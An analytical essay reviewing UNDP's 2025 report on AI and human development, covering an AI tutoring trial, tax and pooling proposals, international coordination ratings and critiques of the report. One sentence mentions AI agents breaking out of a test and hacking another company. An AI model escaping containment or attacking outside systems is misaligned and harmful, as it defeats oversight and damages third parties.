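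A few years' experience may protect workers less if they don't have a degree. In occupations where few workers have one, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extended to workers up to age 30.

The same question arises in schools, where the Report suggests that AI tutoring could help disadvantaged students catch up. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI tutoring in Sierra Leone, run with the non-profit Fab AI. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. For eight weeks, half the classes used Google's Gemini tutor in two of their four weekly lessons. Teachers planned and led these lessons, and pairs of students shared a device. The other classes had their usual lessons.

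Scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes, enough to move the median student to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google has an interest in a good result, but an outside company designed the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

Students who started with higher scores gained much more. The benefit rose by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in starting score. Google's estimates imply that a student who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below would gain about 0.06. All the gain came from grade 8, and grade 7 students did slightly worse than those in ordinary lessons. But girls gained at least as much as boys, and weak readers gained about as much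 as strong ones.

The trial therefore offers some hope for poor countries, but less for their weakest students. Its result differs from the call-centre finding, perhaps because a new agent can often pass on a good answer without fully understanding it, while a student has to solve test problems alone. Google's team suspects that motivation and digital skills hold weaker students back, but the trial didn't test this. Students shared devices, so the researchers couldn't match individual conversations with Gemini to test scores.

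## How does the Report propose to share AI's benefits, and do its arguments hold?

UNDP's 2025 report gives far more detailed advice to governments acting alone than to governments acting together. Chapter 6 sets out three directions for national policy: build a complementarity economy, steer innovation towards human development, and invest in health and education. Chapter 5 covers international cooperation. This balance is bad for the poorest countries, which have the least money and influence to act alone.

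### What the national policies would do for a poorer country

The Report proposes that governments build a complementarity economy by using taxes and subsidies to make helping workers with AI more profitable than replacing them. It suggests rebalancing taxes on capital and labour, and favours a broad tax on capital income over a "robot tax", which could hold back innovation in one field. Governments would also fund research on AI that helps workers, give workers a say in how employers use it, and support people who lose their jobs.

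Most of these proposals cost money that poor countries lack. Developing economies struggle to raise tax revenue above 15 percent of GDP, a level that the Report links to better growth. AI could help tax offices spot fraud. But a tax on capital income raises the most money in countries with a lot of capital, and a government in Malawi has little hope of taxing the profits of a chip designer in California.

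The Report also suggests that the change may need little new physical investment, provided that people have electricity and internet access. In the poorest countries, providing that access is most of the problem. Workers also need computers. In Latin America, many people whose jobs could benefit from AI don't use a computer at work, so cheaper AI software wouldn't help them much.

The Report's innovation policies aim to change what developers build. Existing benchmarks mostly measure a model's performance and safety. The Report proposes new ones that measure what AI contributes to people's wellbeing, opportunities and agency, along with tax incentives and government purchasing that reward AI for these contributions. However, a poor country buys too little AI for its purchasing to influence developers. Developers care about benchmark scores because customers and investors look at them, so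 a benchmark of how well AI helps rural nurses would influence them only if a large buyer, such as an aid agency or a group of health ministries, chose products by their scores.

Research partnerships are also part of this direction. Collaborative AI research grew fastest in low HDI countries between 2014 and 2023, but they started so low that the absolute gap with very high HDI countries widened. For example, a country that goes from 10 papers to 100 grows tenfold but still falls further behind one that goes from 10,000 to 20,000.

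The Report also warns against "vanity" AI projects that have little to do with what a country already produces. This is similar to the World Bank's advice to adopt and adapt existing tools first.

The education proposals are the most useful for a poor country because they start from methods that work without AI. According to research cited in the Report, structured lessons and teaching children by level rather than age bring benefits worth 65 times their cost in low- and middle-income countries. Giving children laptops in Costa Rica and Peru had no notable effect on their schoolwork. The Report therefore proposes that schools use AI to spread proven methods. But digital resources in schools tend to help less in medium HDI countries than in richer ones, so even a successful programme could widen the gap between countries.

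One health trial challenges the idea of complementarity. Language models diagnosed patients better than doctors did, yet doctors who could consult a model did no better than doctors without one. Presumably the doctors didn't know when to trust it. Better training might fix this, but the result shows that a person and an AI together won't necessarily outperform either alone. In a district with no doctor, it matters more whether a nurse does better with an AI tool than without one.

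### Pooling and the Global Digital Compact

Chapter 5 uses a single sentence to introduce its main proposals for helping poorer countries. Countries could pool access to AI infrastructure, share expertise and develop common policy positions, which would give them more bargaining power.

Pooling could let several governments split the cost of a computing cluster that none could afford or keep busy alone. They could also bargain jointly with a cloud company for lower prices or better support for their languages. But they would have to agree on where to put the cluster, whose work runs first and who pays to replace the chips. The Report leaves these problems open, and its examples of shared compute are national, such as the facility India plans for its researchers and startups.

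The main international agreement in chapter 5 is the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024. Its aims include closing the digital divide and spreading AI's benefits fairly, especially to the least developed countries. Conceição's team particularly emphasizes its provision for a continuing dialogue about AI regulation, informed by science and open to countries that don't build AI. This would give poor countries a say in the discussion but no compute, and the compact doesn't oblige anyone to pay, because it is a political agreement rather than a treaty.

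Neither chapter proposes a fund for sharing AI, estimates the programme's cost or makes any organisation responsible for it. The large sums in chapter 5 are for projects in rich economies: $500 billion for Stargate, a private partnership to build AI infrastructure in the United States, and €200 billion for the European Union's response. The closest thing to an international sharing scheme is Current AI, a partnership that aims to open up datasets and tools for public use and is backed by the French government and companies including Google.

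The gap may partly reflect how Conceição's team thinks about governance. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* reports that some people, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman, want a central AI regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Report is more sympathetic to a loose network of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Such a network can spread standards well enough, but a programme to share AI's benefits also needs someone to hold the money. The main examples of such networks, the G7 and the OECD, also have no low-income members.

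### Is AI a zero-sum race?

The argument for cooperation runs through chapter 5 in pieces. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Countries and companies tend to treat AI as a race in which one side's gain is another's loss.
2. Nothing in the technology forces them to. The kind of race depends on how each side reads the others' intentions, and believing in a zero-sum race can bring one about.
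3. AI offers gains open to everyone and creates risks that everyone shares, so a zero-sum view wastes gains and leaves risks unmanaged.
4. Countries can cooperate on some things while competing on others.
5. Most poorer countries can't spend billions on competing, so they need support to take part in supplying AI.

Governments should therefore cooperate, including by pooling what poorer countries lack.

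The claim about beliefs draws on Schmid and others (2025), who place AI races on a spectrum from an open innovation race to an arms race. The middle of the spectrum is a "geopolitical innovation race", in which countries seek wealth and status as well as security. This description is sensible, but it makes the problem sound easier to fix than it is. If a rival is building AI weapons, a government's fear of them is accurate.

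Whether everyone gains from sharing AI depends on what countries share. A farmer in Kenya can use an open-weight model without taking anything from a user in Ohio. But while chips are scarce, a chip sent to Nairobi isn't available in Virginia. And a country can only have a military advantage relative to other countries. So the argument that everyone gains works well for models, data and know-how, but less well for compute.

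A larger problem is that the leading country may do better alone, even if cooperation produces the most benefit in total. Suppose cooperation would be worth 5 to the United States and 5 to Kenya, while going alone would be worth 7 to the United States and nothing to Kenya. The total is higher with cooperation (10 against 7), but the United States would still refuse unless it got something in return. The Report asserts that everyone, including companies, stands to benefit from carrying out the compact, but doesn't estimate what the leaders would gain or give up. Without that estimate, it is unclear why the United States or Nvidia should want cooperation, even though the argument shows why poor countries should.

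### Where countries have reasons to coordinate

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, approached the question from the side of these incentives. They considered four reasons for countries to coordinate:

- **Cross-border effects:** one country's AI affects people in others.
- **Regulatory arbitrage:** companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest.
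- **Uneven capacity:** some governments can't regulate AI well by themselves.
- **Interoperability:** systems or rules work better if they are compatible.

The Report reproduces their ratings for nine policy areas, shown here with the strongest cases first:

| Policy area | Overall | Cross-border effects | Regulatory arbitrage | Uneven capacity | Interoperability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
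| Oversight of compute providers | High | High | High | High | High |
| Risk management protocols | High | High | High | High | Mixed |
| Model evaluations | High | High | High | Mixed | High |
| Incident monitoring | High | High | Mixed | High | High |
| Content provenance | High | Mixed | Mixed | High | High |
| Data provenance | Mixed | High | High | Low | Mixed |
| Chip distribution | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | High | Low |
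| Data privacy | Low | Mixed | Low | Low | Low |
| Bias mitigation | Low | Low | Low | Mixed | Low |

Oversight of compute providers is the only area that rates high on every count. If one country makes cloud companies check who is training dangerous models, customers can rent chips in another, and the resulting harm can still cross borders. Similar reasoning applies to incident monitoring, since a failure in one country can serve as a warning to others.

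All five areas rated high are about checking AI or managing its risks. The two areas closest to sharing its benefits rate lower. Chip distribution, which affects who gets compute, rates high only for uneven capacity. Bias mitigation, which affects whether models work for people unlike their builders, doesn't rate high on anything.

Given these ratings, Conceição's best evidence for international coordination supports a safety programme much more than a sharing programme. The ratings don't count against sharing, because the four reasons concern incentives to coordinate rules and leave out fairness and the needs of poor countries. The case for giving poor countries compute has to be based on fairness, or on something donors would get in return, such as new customers or political influence.

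The low rating for bias is also debatable, because some bias seems to cross borders. ChatGPT's answers best fit the values of people in very high HDI countries, and a country without its own AI developers can do little about that by regulating local companies.

Safety coordination could indirectly help countries share AI's benefits. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that an agreed way to check developers' claims could make it easier to share AI technology and distribute its benefits more fairly. A government that can verify how others use powerful chips has less reason to withhold them. But the same checks could become a reason to keep countries out. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan raised this worry at the UN in September 2026, when it backed calls to slow frontier AI but warned against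 "a new form of gatekeeping".

### What governments and the UN have done since

The UN now has the scientific body that the compact's dialogue needed, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the panel's 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026. On 1 July, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (Irish Examiner, 2026) reported that the panel had warned about uneven adoption and proposed a shared framework for responsible development. The panel can inform governments about the gap, but it doesn't control the money and compute needed to close it.

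AI has also become a much bigger subject at the UN. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, and the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

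That deal fits the high rating for incident monitoring, but a more immediate reason for it was that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company in July. The United States remains wary of going further. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Leaders were still proposing ways to share AI's benefits. Jahangir and Hendrix reported that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, suggested a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits. Turkey's president called for a UN convention on AI. *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026), from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, lists capacity as one of the three themes of a meeting held that week. The Report quotes Guterres warning against a world of AI haves and have-nots. He is stepping down at what *A Defining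 Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls a critical moment.

Mills reports that China has set up its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. If it provides compute or training, poor countries will have gained from the rivalry between great powers. The argument against zero-sum races barely allows for that possibility, though such help may come with pressure to take sides.

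### Who chooses?

Juan Grigera, who studies technological change and development at King's College London, criticises the Report's idea of choice in "AI and Development: Free Choice or Laws of Motion?", an article in *Development and Change*. *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises his argument. Grigera credits Conceição's team with rejecting the old view that technology remakes the world whatever people want. But he objects to the word "we", because a worker dismissed by an algorithm, or a civilian in a war zone where AI picks targets, has no share in the choice.

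UNDP's *Where the AI arc bends* describes these choices as human agency expressed through institutions, incentives and investment. That is more precise than "we", but it does not specify whose institutions and whose investment.

Chapter 5, which is about "power over" people, answers more of the objection. It defines this power as the ability to affect people's prospects, options or beliefs. The stakes are higher when few people hold power over many, and when the effects on someone's life are severe or affect many parts of it. By this test, an algorithm that ranks posts for billions of users matters more than a niche business tool.

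Good results aren't enough to justify such power, because people also care about how it is used and who holds it. For example, a welfare office could use an accurate algorithm to set benefits and still treat claimants unfairly if they couldn't contest its decisions. The chapter's main example is recommender systems, which select what people see online, often to keep them on a platform longer. Users' only real choice is often to accept the company's terms or stay away.

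Chapter 5 names the dominant AI firms and lists the dangers of concentration, including locked-in customers, barriers to new companies and innovation that neglects social needs. Grigera is therefore wrong about this chapter when he complains that the Report mentions the companies behind AI only in passing, if at all. He adds that the United States and China account for 88 percent of the relevant foundation models (large general-purpose ones), and that fewer than 20 corporations have made almost every notable model since 2014.

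He also found that the word "AI" appears about ten times a page, and about twice a page as the grammatical subject of verbs such as "promise" and "reshape". This is weak evidence without a comparison, since any long report on AI will contain many such sentences. Chapter 5's claim that some AI models themselves have power over people is a better example for him. A bank that lets a model refuse loans has chosen to do so, and describing the power as the model's draws attention away from the bank.

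A more serious weakness is that this analysis of power has little effect on the remedies in chapter 6. The chapter recommends competition policy, but relies heavily on partnerships between governments and companies. One example is the Partnership on AI, which was founded by Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Grigera warns that hopeful talk of choice could steer development finance towards the companies that limit everyone else's options. He has a point, because if an aid agency pays for cloud computing in a poor country, much of the money is likely to go to Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

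### Data labelling, hollowed-out jobs and radiology

People in poorer countries do most of the labelling of AI training data, for a small share of the money. According to King's Global Affairs, Grigera argues that the Report mentions this once and draws no conclusions from it. That criticism is slightly unfair, because the same passage calls for fair pay and decent conditions at every stage of the supply chain. But it doesn't explain who would set or enforce the pay.

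Labour standards are not among the nine areas in the table. This is a missed opportunity, since better pay for labellers would be one of the most direct ways to share AI's benefits. A country that raised standards alone could lose the work to a cheaper one, so there is a good case for international coordination.

Grigera also distinguishes augmentation that gives workers more control over their work from augmentation that gives them less, though workers may produce more in both cases. For example, an architect who tests designs with generative software gains control, while a council officer who used to write replies to residents and now approves machine-written ones loses some.

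Conceição's team is aware of the danger. Its definition of a complementarity economy includes limiting AI that curbs workers' agency, and a box by two International Labour Organization (ILO) researchers describes car factories where software sets the pace of work and traces mistakes to individual workers. But neither the survey nor the estimates of job exposure measure this difference, so the council officer's case could look like a success in both.

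The Report and Grigera mostly agree on productivity. Grigera cites a 2026 ILO review that found reliable gains mainly in controlled experiments on well-defined tasks, and no detectable gains yet across whole economies. The Report had already described large-scale gains as elusive. So most of the benefits that countries might share have not yet materialized.

Conceição's team uses radiology to show AI and people working together. Grigera attributes the continued demand for radiologists to limits on training places and staff shortages. A shortage shows that AI hasn't replaced radiologists, but not that it has created work for them. Better evidence would be demand for radiologists growing faster in hospitals that use more AI than in similar hospitals that use less.

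He also points to a study that found more burnout among radiologists who use AI. The Report cites a similar finding, with the risk highest among those with heavy workloads or little acceptance of AI. AI may not be the cause, since overstretched departments may be quicker to adopt it. Still, a stable number of jobs is poor evidence that the jobs have got better.

The Report suggests that AI could help community health workers screen for cancer. In his strongest point about poor countries, Grigera argues that they mainly lack scanners, maintenance and staff trained to take usable images, without which software that reads scans is of little use.
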